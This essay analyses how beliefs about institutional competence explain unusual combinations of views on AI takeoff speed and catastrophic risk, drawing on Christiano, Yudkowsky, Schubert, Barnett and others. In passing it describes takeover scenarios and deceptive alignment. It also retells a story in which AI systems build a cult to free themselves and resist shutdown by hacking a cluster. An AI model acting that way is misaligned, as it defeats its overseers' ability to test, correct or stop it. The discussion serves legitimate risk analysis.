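# How beliefs about institutional competence explain unusual combinations of views on AI takeoff and AI risk

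## Takeoff speed, warning time and the usual pairing of views

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about how long it will last, and many use their answer to judge how dangerous it will be. People who expect AI to advance gradually are usually less worried about catastrophe than people who expect a sudden jump.

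The pattern has exceptions. Two people may both expect a takeoff of about ten years, with powerful AI systems in daily use long before the most dangerous ones exist, yet one thinks it likely that AI will kill everyone or permanently escape human control and the other thinks this unlikely. Takeoff speed cannot explain their disagreement. They may disagree about how hard alignment is, meaning the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Or they may agree on that too, and disagree about what governments and AI companies will do with the ten years. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, report that even people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often end up far apart on both timelines and risk.

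### Two measures of speed

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. As AI Impacts, a research group, summarises his categories, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The group adds that the criteria for a takeoff having happened are generally ambiguous. The measured length depends on which events mark the start and end, so two forecasters who choose different starting events will report different speeds for the same future.

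In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test instead, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The four-year interval must end before the one-year interval begins. Otherwise every takeoff would count as slow, because, barring a slump, any year in which output doubles is also part of a four-year interval in which it at least doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 percent. At 3 percent a year, doubling takes about 23 years. A slow takeoff therefore includes several years of unprecedented growth before growth becomes explosive. Christiano expects this because he thinks somebody will build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI before anybody builds the real thing,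 and that the slightly worse version will already transform the economy.

A takeoff can count as slow and still take only five years, because the one-year doubling can directly follow the four-year one. Christiano expected the step from very powerful to incredibly powerful AI to take years, which is a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definitions. In Christiano's sense, which has become common, a slow takeoff runs over years, with powerful and visible AI systems in use before the most dangerous ones exist. A fast takeoff lasts days to months and leaves little time between the first clear signs and the most dangerous systems. Some writers prefer "soft" and "hard", as in *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, the record of a 2021 exchange in which Christiano defended the soft version.

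A known weakness of the economic test is that it can classify a takeoff as fast even when AI grows at a steady rate. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI accounts for 1 percent of world output and grows fourfold every year while the rest stands still. Total output then rises by 3 percent in the first year, 12 percent in the second, 42 percent in the third and 118 percent in the fourth. Output has doubled within a year and no complete four-year doubling came before it, so the takeoff counts as fast. Yet the AI part grew at the same rate throughout, and anyone watching it could have followed its growth. The time people have with weaker systems before the strongest arrive is a better measure of how much warning they will get, and GDP is a poor gauge of that time.

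### Why slow usually goes with safe

People who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect less risk, because a slow takeoff gives more warning time. Weaker systems come first and go wrong in ways that people can see. One of them may cause a warning shot, an incident that shows a serious danger without being a global catastrophe. Developers can test their safety methods on these weaker systems and fix the ones that fail before the next generation. Legislators also have more time to act, which matters because passing a law often takes years and enforcing it takes more.

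A fast takeoff removes all of them. The first clear warning sign and the most dangerous system arrive within weeks of each other, so developers have to rely on methods they have tried only on much weaker systems, and legislatures do not act that quickly.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of inference, records the optimistic half of this reasoning. One chain argues from physical and infrastructural limits on the speed of an AI takeover that society has time to observe, debate and respond to early signs. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* goes further, arguing that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, so it is worth giving up some time now to get more later. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most mental tasks.) This makes sense only if people do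 something during takeoff that they could not have done earlier.

The best-known picture of the fast and worried position comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of catastrophe from AI. In a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he borrowed the phrase "brain in a box in a basement" to describe his scenario. The *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate* describes a programming team, much like the teams of the day, that finds some deep new insights and combines them with what other scientists have published. After working for a while in its basement, the team creates an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. An intelligence explosion follows, in which each improvement helps the AI make the next one.

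Hanson and Yudkowsky then argued about what such a machine could do. Yudkowsky described an AI that absorbs information from the internet, works out how proteins fold, and emails a DNA sequence to a laboratory that ships back the proteins within seventy-two hours. He added that a mind running a million times faster than a human one would experience a subjective year in thirty-one seconds. Hanson restated the claim as one computer in one basement taking over the world "within a few weeks", and found it hard to believe. He thought mental ability was mostly content, meaning the knowledge and routines a civilisation has built up, so a machine with a clever design but little content would start far behind. He compared it to a better-planned city in the desert, which would not empty New York. Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees have nearly the same brain areas as humans and take no part in the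 economy, so a small change in design can matter enormously. Hanson granted that a box vastly smarter than any million people would be a problem. They largely agreed about the danger of such a machine, but disagreed about whether it could arrive so suddenly and in one place.

In a later paper, printed in the same volume as the debate, Yudkowsky framed the question in terms of returns. He used k, a metaphor from nuclear chain reactions, for how much further improvement each improvement brings. If k is slightly above one, AI gradually speeds up the world economy as it takes over more mental work. Hanson's forecast fits this case, although he expected the economy eventually to double in somewhere between a month and a year. The upheaval would then come, in the words of Hanson and Yudkowsky's volume, on "a timescale which gives humans some chance to react". If k is far above one and AI can improve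 without waiting for new chip factories, a single AI can pull ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky thought that, in this case, strategies that depend on people reacting to AI systems and restraining them are unlikely to succeed in the long run.

The basement setting is out of date, since AI companies now put new capabilities into products with hundreds of millions of users. But if a takeoff ran its course in a few weeks inside a large company's data centre, outsiders would have about as little evidence of it as if it had happened in a basement.

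The standard text for the slow and unworried position is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, and expects its transformative effects to take decades because AI methods, their applications and the adoption of those applications each advance at their own pace. It expects people and organisations to stay in control throughout, and argues that this requires no "drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs". A later companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), explains that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, long after the laboratory research, which gives individuals, companies and policymakers many points at which to step in. Narayanan told the magazine Persuasion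 that the disagreement with other camps is partly about the claim that the transformation will take only a year or two, and he linked that claim to what normal policy levers can do.

Narayanan and Kapoor fit the pairing only in part. They expect AI to affect society slowly even if capabilities advance rapidly. Sarma and colleagues likewise treat the speed of capability gains and the speed of diffusion as separate points of dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people can control AI without first solving alignment, and that controlling it this way is not especially hard. They are therefore calm partly because they think the problem is easy, and only partly because they expect to have a long time to solve it. In a footnote to the guide, they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, the process that drives the basement scenario.

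### What people do with the warning

People who argue that a slow takeoff is safer because it gives more warning seldom state a further assumption, that somebody will use the warning well. If developers and governments carry on as before despite ten years of increasingly clear evidence, they will still reach the dangerous systems, just later.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) come close to stating the premise in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*. They point out that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker need not wait for organisations to adopt anything. Protection has to come from resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Resilience takes legislation, money, cooperation between agencies and early warning systems, and they write that the US federal government "isn't exactly well known for being competent at this set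 of tasks". They still prefer this approach to emergency restrictions on AI companies, and hope that policymakers will get better at it. A reader who accepts the rest of their account but doesn't share that hope has good reason to worry about misuse even if adoption is slow.

Such a reader doubts institutional competence, which here means how reliably governments and AI developers take sufficient action once they can see a danger. A person's view of institutional competence need not follow from their view of takeoff speed, so they can expect either a fast or a slow takeoff with either high or low worry about AI risk.

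| | Catastrophe likely | Catastrophe unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects a slow takeoff** | Slow-takeoff pessimist (unusual): the warning comes, and people waste it or do too little | Usual pairing: the warning comes, and people use it |
| **Expects a fast takeoff** | Usual pairing: nobody has time to react | Fast-takeoff optimist (unusual): time is short, and people still do enough |

Slow-takeoff pessimists have a growing literature. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes a recent class of scenarios called "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose control piece by piece, without a sudden takeover. One of its examples is Krook (2025), who expects a "slow and irrevocable decline" of human autonomy up to a tipping point. In that scenario, people have time to challenge the AI systems before the tipping point, but nobody does.

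A person's view of institutional competence is one of several beliefs that can lead to an unusual combination of views on takeoff and risk. Another is how hard they think alignment is. Someone who thinks it is easy may be calm about a fast takeoff whatever governments do, while an extra decade of warning will not much reassure a person who thinks it is nearly impossible.

Arguments about competence also tend to conflate seeing a danger, acting on it and responding adequately. People with the power to do something about a danger see it when they know of it and believe it is real. They act on it when they change something as a result, such as by passing a law or delaying a product. Their response is adequate when the change comes in time and is enough for the actual difficulty of the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor note that American air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle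 of the last century, although the enormous costs of not modernising it have become apparent. People have seen that problem for years without fixing it. Kapoor and Narayanan also mention a letter in which members of Congress urged better federal coordination on cyber risks, which is an action but so far only a request. Their more successful example is the early internet, where worms did billions of dollars of damage and fifteen-year-olds could for a while take down leading shopping sites. Defenders responded with automated testing, better patching and rewards for reporting flaws, which worked well enough in the end.

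Takeoff speed mainly affects whether people see the danger and how much time they have left to act. It has much less effect on whether their actions are sufficient, which depends on how hard the problem turns out to be, and people can visibly do a great deal and still fall short. Stefan Schubert's "sleepwalk bias", the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to avert a disaster they foresee, is primarily a claim about whether people act. Yudkowsky's "inadequate equilibrium", a stable bad outcome that no participant can profitably change alone, describes how a problem can persist even when many people see it clearly.

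## The view that societies act once danger is visible

Under pressure, people often work hard to prevent a disaster, and forecasters often fail to allow for this. The philosopher Stefan Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, named this failure sleepwalk bias because the forecaster in effect assumes that everyone else will walk into the disaster asleep. One of his examples is Karl Marx, who expected the ruling classes to do nothing that would head off a bloody revolution. Others are predictions that the world would run short of resources, and the fear that computers would fail in the year 2000. Schubert thinks most or all of these could have ended in catastrophe if people had not worked hard to prevent it.

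He had existential risk in mind, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. If people who study such risks share the bias, they are too pessimistic, because they overlook the enormous efforts others will make to avoid catastrophe.

### Predictions and warnings

Schubert suggests two causes. One is that extrapolating a trend is easy because it takes a single step, while working out how people will react to the trend takes many steps, most of them guesses. The other is that people confuse predictions, which are what the speaker would bet on, with warnings, which describe what the speaker expects to happen unless people take appropriate action.

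Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose a disaster has a 60 percent chance of happening if nobody acts and a 5 percent chance if people make a serious effort. The overall risk is then:

(chance of a serious effort × 5%) + (chance of no effort × 60%)

A forecaster who thinks a serious effort is 80 percent likely puts the risk at 16 percent. One who thinks it is only 20 percent likely puts the risk at 49 percent, about three times as high, even though the two agree completely about how dangerous the situation is and how well an effort would work. If the first forecaster is right about how people will respond, the second has sleepwalk bias. The 60 percent figure is a warning about the risk if no serious effort is made, and anyone who repeats it without that condition is making a much too gloomy prediction.

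Schubert thinks people usually confuse the two kinds of prediction without noticing, but he also sees why someone might blur them on purpose. A warning that disaster will follow "if no action is taken" moves few people, because everybody knows that someone will act. A prediction that disaster is likely, all things considered, is more alarming and so more likely to change what people do. If it does, the prediction turns out wrong, but it has been useful because it made disaster less likely.

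### How a forecast can defeat itself

Suppose that the risk of some disaster is 60 percent if experts publish a forecast of zero, and that people are frightened into cutting the risk by one point for every two points the experts add to the forecast. If the experts publish 60 percent, the real risk falls to 30 percent, half their forecast. If they then publish 30 percent instead, people relax, the risk rises to 45 percent, and the forecast is too low.

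*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a later essay that builds on Schubert's, calls this a paradox because publishing a forecast changes the risk being forecast. A reader replied that the paradox is usually avoidable. In the example, if experts publish a forecast of 40 percent, the real risk will be 40 percent. Such a self-consistent forecast always exists if the real risk changes smoothly with the published one, even when someone is forecasting many quantities at once. It may not exist if the reaction is abrupt. Suppose a government does nothing about forecasts below 30 percent, which leaves the risk at 50 percent, but takes strong measures at 30 percent or above, which cuts the risk to 10 percent. Then no published figure can be right, because a forecast of 50 percent lowers the risk to 10 percent and a forecast of 10 percent leaves it at 50 percent. The reader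 thought most real forecasts were unlike this. Even in such a case, a consistent figure exists if nobody knows exactly where the government's threshold lies, because the chance of action then rises gradually with the forecast.

The temptation to exaggerate remains even after experts find the consistent figure. An honest forecast of 40 percent leaves the risk at 40 percent, while a forecast of 90 percent is badly wrong but lowers the risk to 15 percent. Experts who care more about avoiding the disaster than about their forecasting record have a reason to publish 90 percent, at least until the public learns to discount what they say.

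Reassuring forecasts can defeat themselves in the same way. In the example, a forecast of 10 percent leads to a real risk of 55 percent. Schubert raises this point against his own argument. He writes that if pessimistic predictions may be self-defeating, optimistic ones may be too, and that it would be dangerous to let the idea of sleepwalk bias reduce work on existential risk, given how much is at stake and how few people work on it. The optimistic view of institutions is therefore true only while enough people act on the possibility that it is wrong.

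The later essay proposes publishing conditional forecasts, one for the case where society responds and one for the case where it doesn't. Neither forecast depends on how people react to it, because each already specifies the reaction. The essay suggests that this would help climate scientists, many of whom sound more alarming in the popular media than in their papers, perhaps because they fear that accounting for society's response in a forecast would weaken that response. It also suggests that part of the wide disagreement about AI risk comes from different unstated assumptions about how much companies will spend on safety or how strict regulation will be, so people who seem to disagree about the technology may actually disagree about how society will respond.

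Conditional forecasts help only if the condition is precise, though. "If governments regulate AI strictly" could mean licences and inspections, or a law that companies satisfy with paperwork, so two forecasters can agree on the wording and still imagine very different responses.

### When people do sleepwalk

A week or a decade of warning can go to waste, and Schubert never denied it. After readers challenged his essay with counterexamples, he added five conditions under which sleepwalking is more likely:

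1. The catastrophe comes too fast for anyone to react.
2. Nobody is sure that it will happen, or the people who could act cannot easily observe it coming. He mentions the financial crisis and, possibly, AGI.
3. People can observe it, but it doesn't feel pressing enough, especially to voters, to displace more immediate concerns. Here he mentions climate change.
4. Conflict gets in the way, as in the First World War, or free-riding does, as with climate change, where each country gains by leaving the costly work to others.
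5. The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

He groups the first two, and "in a way" the third, as problems of observing the disaster in time to act. The last two concern the ability to act once people have identified the problem. The hedge about the third is fair, because voters may know that a problem exists and still rank it below the price of petrol. The fifth can cause failure even when people are alert, spend heavily and cooperate.

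The first condition matters most for the debate about takeoff. A fast takeoff meets it almost by definition, so sleepwalk bias alone is not a reason to be calm about one. The second is also likely to hold if the decisive progress happens inside a company over a few weeks. A slow takeoff removes the first condition and weakens the second. It also gives people more time to overcome the fourth and fifth, but rival companies and governments can remain rivals for ten years, and a longer takeoff doesn't by itself make alignment easy.

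Schubert also guesses that forecasters don't distinguish enough between disasters that people will plausibly sleepwalk into and disasters that they won't. A forecaster might, for example, assume a 50 percent chance of neglect for every danger, when the true chance is 10 percent for a visible problem with a cheap fix and 90 percent for an obscure one that divides great powers. That forecaster would overestimate neglect of the first problem and underestimate neglect of the second. Schubert expects overestimates to be more common. But he advises modeling each risk separately, and someone who does this for AI could end up more worried.

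The bias is therefore only what he calls a *pro tanto* reason for less worry, meaning that other reasons can outweigh it. He adds that people who work on existential risk have thought about these questions a great deal and may have overcome the bias or even overcorrected for it. If so, telling them to be more optimistic would make their forecasts worse.

### How good the evidence is

Schubert supports his claim with examples, and readers responded with others. One cited the crisis of 1914, the German invasion of the Soviet Union, the *Titanic* and the crash of 2008 as cases in which people had every reason to expect sensible action and did not get it. Schubert asked whether the reader meant these as cases of sleepwalking or of people wrongly predicting that somebody would act. Only wrong predictions of that kind would count against him. He claims that people expect sleepwalking more often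 than it happens, which can't be refuted by a disaster that people slept through or proved by one that they averted.

Another reader proposed testing the claim by collecting a representative sample of predictions and warnings and checking how they turned out, but admitted that this would be hard. Schubert offers no such sample, and selected examples can't replace one, because failed prophecies of doom and ignored warnings are both easy to find. His examples show that the bias exists in some cases, but not how common it is.

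When people work to avert a disaster and it doesn't happen, it can be hard to tell why the prediction failed, even if their success is well documented. The forecaster may have underestimated their work or overestimated the danger. Only the first mistake is sleepwalk bias. In the earlier calculation, the second would mean that the 60 percent was too high from the start. The distinction matters for AI because an exaggerated danger would have passed whatever institutions did, so its passing isn't evidence of how well they cope with a real one.

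The record of past existential dangers is also hard to interpret. It contains only dangers that humanity survived, because nobody would be left to look back on an extinction, so it would look the same whether people had been skilful or merely lucky.

Scott Adams, the cartoonist who drew *Dilbert*, proposed a stronger version of the view that is less hedged than Schubert's and harder to defend. Under his "law of slow-moving disasters", humanity finds a way to avoid any slow disaster it can see coming. As quoted in the discussion under Schubert's essay, he pointed out that farmers improved their methods and so escaped the famine Thomas Malthus had predicted, that the Cold War never became an all-out nuclear war, that drillers kept finding oil, and that American debt had not destroyed the economy.

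Readers disputed most of the list. One noted that Adams had substituted the deficit, which is what the government borrows each year, for the debt. The deficit was shrinking, but the debt was still growing. Another doubted that the Cold War was a case of people seeing a disaster coming and avoiding it, because there were several close calls and the Soviet Union's collapse surprised almost everyone. One reader said Malthus had argued that food would run out *if* population grew without limit, and that population need not do so. On that reading, Adams treated a warning as a failed prediction, which is the confusion Schubert describes.

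Schubert rejected the law for a different reason. Adams makes a claim about the overall outcome, while Schubert identifies one source of error that makes forecasts more pessimistic. Other errors may make them more optimistic, and he allows that these could be stronger, so that people are on balance too optimistic about existential risk. One clear failure to prevent a slow and visible disaster would therefore refute Adams's claim but not Schubert's.

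The law is also vague about how much harm people may suffer before they no longer count as having avoided a disaster. Smoking deaths fell in rich countries after decades of warnings, but many millions of people had died by then. If "avoid" is defined loosely enough, the law is true of anything that humanity survives. Even at face value, it covers only disasters that are both slow and visible, so it is irrelevant to someone who expects a fast takeoff.

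### From disasters in general to AI

In November 2023 Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, applied Schubert's general point to AI. He thought many stories of AI catastrophe rested on an unstated premise, which he called "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". In these stories the wider world ignores the danger or does little about it, and serious regulation arrives only if a small community of AI risk researchers dramatically changes the course of events.

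Barnett traced the assumption that the public would be inattentive to Yudkowsky's basement scenario, in which people have no reason to take notice beforehand and regulators can reasonably be left out. He argued that people had kept this assumption after the scenario had stopped being plausible. He expected governments to regulate AI as they had regulated many earlier technologies, with stricter and wider rules as the systems grew more powerful.

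One of his examples came from *The next decades might be wild* (2022), a speculative story by the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn about life with steadily improving AI. In the section set in the 2030s, hackers steal and publish a drug company's AI model, and somebody uses it to design a pathogen that kills about a thousand people. An AI personal assistant sends messages to isolated people near its data centre, apparently to build a cult that will free it. A medical AI breaks into a computing cluster and resists being turned off until its operators have to destroy the facility. People who follow the news, and the incentives around them, are the same as before these technologies, and the public forgets each incident about as quickly as an oil spill or a cryptocurrency scam.

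Schubert thought this reaction implausible. He pointed out that people understand oil spills and don't normally take one as a sign that many more are coming. An AI incident would involve a new and poorly understood technology that becomes substantially more powerful every year, so people would react to what the incident suggested about the next year as well as to the damage. This is a good reply to the comparison with oil spills, since a thousand deaths from the first weapon of its kind would make people more afraid of what comes next than a thousand deaths from a familiar cause. The reply works less well once incidents have become routine. If AI systems misbehave every week for years and the damage stays limited, people may come to see these incidents much as they see oil spills.

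Hobbhahn used chemical spills as a model of what the public forgets, but a campaigner has since used one to argue that accidents make the public insist on rules. In July 2026, after OpenAI had disclosed a cyber incident, The National (2026) quoted Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for regulation of technology companies. He asked readers to imagine a chemical company announcing that a potent product had eaten through its container and spilled into the surrounding community. He argued that nobody would marvel at the engineering and that people would demand transparency and stronger guardrails against worse spills. His comparison shows how a campaigner thinks people should respond to an AI incident, which is weaker evidence than an actual response.

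The public in Hobbhahn's story forgets the news, but in the same decade it also demands regulation, much as it demanded regulation of banks after 2008. Governments respond with laws that achieve almost nothing except better poll numbers, because AI is hard to define in law, officials are close to the companies, and the companies pay a lot of tax. Schubert's objection applies to the forgetting but not to the ineffective laws, so a reader could accept everything Schubert wrote about oil spills and still expect Hobbhahn's outcome.

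### Why Barnett expected regulation

Barnett gave three reasons to expect sensible rules. People think ahead and often, though not always, listen to well-informed experts. AI will improve continuously and noticeably over years, which gives researchers time to study and demonstrate what can go wrong. And people naturally don't want AI to kill everyone.

The second reason assumes a slow takeoff, so Barnett's optimism about institutions depends partly on his view of takeoff speed, and someone who expects a sudden jump cannot accept all of it. The third reason supports his optimism less than it seems to. Nearly everybody cares about not dying, but also about wages, growth and staying ahead of rivals, and the dispute is over what they will give up to reduce the risk of dying.

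Barnett cited the events of 2023 as evidence, including an American executive order on AI. He was impressed that politicians and the press had begun to take AI risk seriously while AI was still relatively harmless and had barely affected the economy. He reasoned that if AI risk got this much attention before any great harm, it would get more as the harm grew.

Others think the same society is ignoring the danger. *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* (Chatonsky, 2026) argues that humanity has identified two civilisation-scale risks, climate change and AI, and is taking only the first seriously. Climate change has a scientific panel, an international agreement, hundreds of billions of dollars and, in Australia, mandatory disclosures by listed companies. Chatonsky considers even this inadequate, but enormous compared with the response to AI. Barnett compares the response to AI with the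 almost complete inattention he found in older stories, while Chatonsky compares it with forty years of work on climate change. Both can be right, since a response can be much larger than pessimists predicted and still be small for the size of the problem.

Barnett had asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, which policies he still expected governments not to adopt. Habryka named tests that still work under deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during testing because it has worked out that this serves its own goals. Barnett didn't believe regulators would ignore this possibility or let superficial tests reassure them. If deception proved very hard to detect, he expected researchers to show this by deliberately building small deceptive systems, and regulators to adjust as the evidence grew. He was confident enough to give odds that the United States would adopt such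 rules, though he made no strong claim that the tests would catch every deception.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, respond to the objection that "institutions will adapt" by focusing on the pace of adaptation. They grant much of the objection, noting that aviation, medicine, nuclear energy and finance all developed standards and regulators that manage their hazards. They conclude that improvement is possible, but that past improvement doesn't settle whether safeguards will be adequate in a particular case. They describe the problem as a gap, G(t) = C<sub>AI</sub>(t) − C<sub>control</sub>(t), where C<sub>AI</sub>(t) is what AI systems can do at time *t* that matters in the world, and C<sub>control</sub>(t) is the combined ability of developers, governments and others to understand and restrain them.

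Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the ability to control AI doubles from 10 to 20 while AI capability grows from 12 to 40. The gap widens from 2 to 20 even though institutions have improved a great deal. If both had grown by 10, the gap would have stayed at 2, which helps only if a gap of 2 was already safe. Sienicki and Sienicki concede that there is no agreed scale for either quantity, so the formula cannot be used to determine how well institutions are doing. But it does show that Barnett still needs to establish that regulators will adjust quickly enough, not just that they will adjust.

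Barnett partly agreed. He wrote that governments might act aggressively and still hardly change the chance of extinction, either because they designed their measures poorly or because alignment was too hard for any normal amount of regulation. He saw no strong evidence that alignment was that hard, but poorly designed measures worried him more than inaction did. His example was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which the US Congress passed in 1998 with support from both parties. The law made it illegal to bypass the digital locks on copyrighted material, even where the copying itself was legal. Some critics argue that it did little about piracy and made computer systems less secure by discouraging cryptography research around the world.

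He concluded that people worried about AI should spend less effort pushing for regulation and more on designing it well, through cautious work with experts instead of broad public campaigns. He also thought they should look for dangers that governments are likely to miss, and suggested slow, long-term drift in AI systems' values as an example.

Schubert's warning about optimistic predictions applies to this advice. If campaigners stop because regulation seems certain, and regulation was coming only because they campaigned, Barnett's forecast will be self-defeating. Barnett argued that the timing of the attention in 2023 suggested that impressive new language models were its main cause and campaigners played a smaller part. If he was right, the attention should last without much campaigning. But attention to AI doesn't settle what legislators should do about it, and industry lobbyists will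 keep trying to influence them after campaigners stop.

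## The view that institutions fail even when warned

Barnett expected regulation because people can see AI improving and don't want it to kill them. Yudkowsky doubts that seeing a danger and wanting to avoid it are enough to produce regulation. In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), he argues that intelligent and decent people can keep producing a result that all of them dislike, because each responds sensibly to what the others are doing. He offers this theory as a way to "guess where society will or won't be effective" at reaching goals that most people share. If the theory applies to AI, ten years of visible warning signs could pass with little effect.

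### Three causes of failure

Yudkowsky sorts institutional failures under three causes:

1. The people who decide do not bear the consequences. Somebody has the power to fix a problem but would gain little by fixing it, or would even lose.
2. People who know the answer cannot prove it. The decision-maker has no way to tell them from the many others who also claim to know.
3. A bad arrangement is stable. Everybody would be better off under a different one, but anyone who switches without the others loses.

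He illustrates the second cause with used cars. A sound car may be worth $10,000, but a buyer who can't rule out a hidden fault offers only $8,000. The seller's assurance doesn't help, because a dishonest seller would give the same one. Some owners of sound cars then refuse to sell, so the share of faulty cars on the market rises and buyers offer even less.

Yudkowsky illustrates the third cause with Craigslist, a website for classified ads. Buyers go there because sellers do, and sellers go there because buyers do. If somebody launched a better site, the first person to switch would find it empty. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Yudkowsky puts the most weight on this cause. He isn't surprised when people fail to reach a good outcome that each of them would have reason to abandon. He is frustrated when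 they stay in a bad equilibrium even though a better one would be just as stable if they could move to it together.

### The infant formula

The book's most detailed example is about babies born with too little working bowel to digest food. Hospitals feed them a liquid through a vein until the gut grows and heals. For decades the fat in this liquid came from soybean oil, a practice that began in 1961, when doctors still thought of fat as a single nutrient. Soybean oil lacks a form of omega-3 fat that the body uses as a building material, and its other fats interfere with the body's own production of that form.

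Yudkowsky takes his figures from a popular diet book by Jaminet and Jaminet (2012), who report that 30 percent of babies on soybean oil died by the age of four. They also describe a trial in babies who already had liver damage. Of the 49 who received soybean oil, 12 died and 6 needed a liver transplant (37 percent in total). Of the 42 who received fish oil, 3 died and 1 needed a transplant (just under 10 percent). Yet in 2012 only one American hospital, in Boston, could provide the fish-oil version, and nobody could legally sell it across state lines.

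In the book, a visitor from a better-run world asks a cynical economist why nobody fixes this, and each answer leads to another question.

There were a few dozen small studies but none large enough to settle the matter. Scientists get little credit for confirming someone else's discovery, because the most prestigious journals want new findings. An editor who insisted on confirmation would lose the most exciting papers to rival journals. Universities hire people who publish in the prestigious journals because the strongest candidates do, and those candidates publish there because it helps them get hired.

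Even a large study might not have been enough to get hospitals to change formulas. A doctor who used an unapproved formula would lose their job, and a hospital that kept the doctor on would face lawsuits. Hospitals also had no commercial reason to push for the change, since most of them published no figures on how many patients died. The first hospital to publish its figures would have alarmed its patients, who would have had nothing to compare them with and might have gone to a hospital that published none.

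Parents and campaigners could protest, but the public hears many angry appeals. People who know nothing about the chemistry of fats can't tell this appeal from the others, just as buyers can't tell the honest seller's car from the rest. The chapter *Moloch's Toolbox (2/2)* then turns to politics. Voters avoid candidates who seem unable to win. Journalists treat an unusual proposal as a blunder, and their coverage makes it one. A politician who tests whether opinion has shifted takes a large personal risk and gets very little of the benefit.

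Nobody in this chain wants babies to die. But several groups would have to change their behavior at once to prevent the deaths, and a doctor or editor who acted alone would be worse off.

American access to the fish-oil product did eventually improve. European regulators had already approved it, and by 2016 American doctors could apply for emergency permission to use it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 2018, less than a year after the book came out. The case is good evidence that institutions can ignore a fixable problem for a long time, but weaker evidence that they will ignore it indefinitely.

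The regulator was also too cautious in this case, since it kept a useful product off the market. People who fear an AI catastrophe worry about the opposite mistake, which is letting a dangerous product onto the market. An agency with the FDA's habits might hold back new AI systems for years, and many of these people would welcome the delay.

### Developers and regulators who see the danger

The head of an AI company might believe that the next system has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the system works well, the company makes a fortune and its head gets much of the credit, but almost all the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Human extinction would kill the head too, so the first cause is weaker here than in the formula case, where no official's life was at risk. But someone may accept a 5 percent risk of death for a chance at enormous success, and eight billion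 other people would face the same risk without the reward.

Regulators tend to avoid the errors that the public can trace back to them. If an approved drug injures people, the public knows to blame the regulator, but patients who die waiting for a drug rarely make the news. This pushes drug regulators towards caution. AI regulators could face the opposite pressure. An official who delays a popular product soon hears complaints from the company and its users, while the harm from approving a dangerous one may appear years later, under a successor.

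The second cause affects even a regulator who wants to be strict. Suppose a safety researcher warns that a new system behaves well only because it can tell when people are testing it. The company's own scientists disagree, and outside experts are divided. The regulator may accept that AI can be dangerous and still be unable to tell whether this system is. A developer with a safe system has the same difficulty as the honest car seller, because a careless developer would offer the same assurances. Developers have less reason to pay for careful testing if it doesn't earn them more trust. Independent inspectors with access to the systems could help, as a trusted mechanic does with used cars, if they have tests that work.

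People may also keep quiet about what they know. In an aside in *Moloch's Toolbox (2/2)*, Yudkowsky reports that in 2017 he often heard from AI researchers who were worried about the safety of AGI but didn't dare say so. Anyone who judged the field's opinion by public statements would have underestimated the worry, which would have given other worried researchers another reason to stay silent.

### A race that neither developer wants

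The third cause can lead two developers to fail even when they understand the danger perfectly. In this invented example, developers A and B compete for a market worth 20. If both slow down or both race, they split the market equally. If only one races, it gets 18 and the other gets 2. A catastrophe leaves both with nothing. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither races, 30 percent if one does and 50 percent if both do. Each payoff in the table is a developer's share multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

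| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 9, B gets 9 | A gets 1.4, B gets 12.6 |
| **A races** | A gets 12.6, B gets 1.4 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

If B slows down, A gets 9 by slowing down too and 12.6 by racing. If B races, A gets 1.4 by slowing down and 5 by racing. A therefore races whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Both end up with 5 and a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, although both would prefer 9 and a 10 percent chance. Warning them wouldn't help, because they have already taken the risk into account.

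A penalty of more than 3.6 would make slowing down the better choice whatever the rival does, because racing is worth 3.6 more than slowing down in either column. If the regulator catches only half of the developers who race, the penalty has to be more than 7.2. It must also apply to both developers, which is difficult if they are in different countries.

A frightening enough warning shot could also change the payoffs. Suppose an incident convinces both developers that the chance of catastrophe is 60 percent if one races and 80 percent if both do.

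| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 9, B gets 9 | A gets 0.8, B gets 7.2 |
| **A races** | A gets 7.2, B gets 0.8 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

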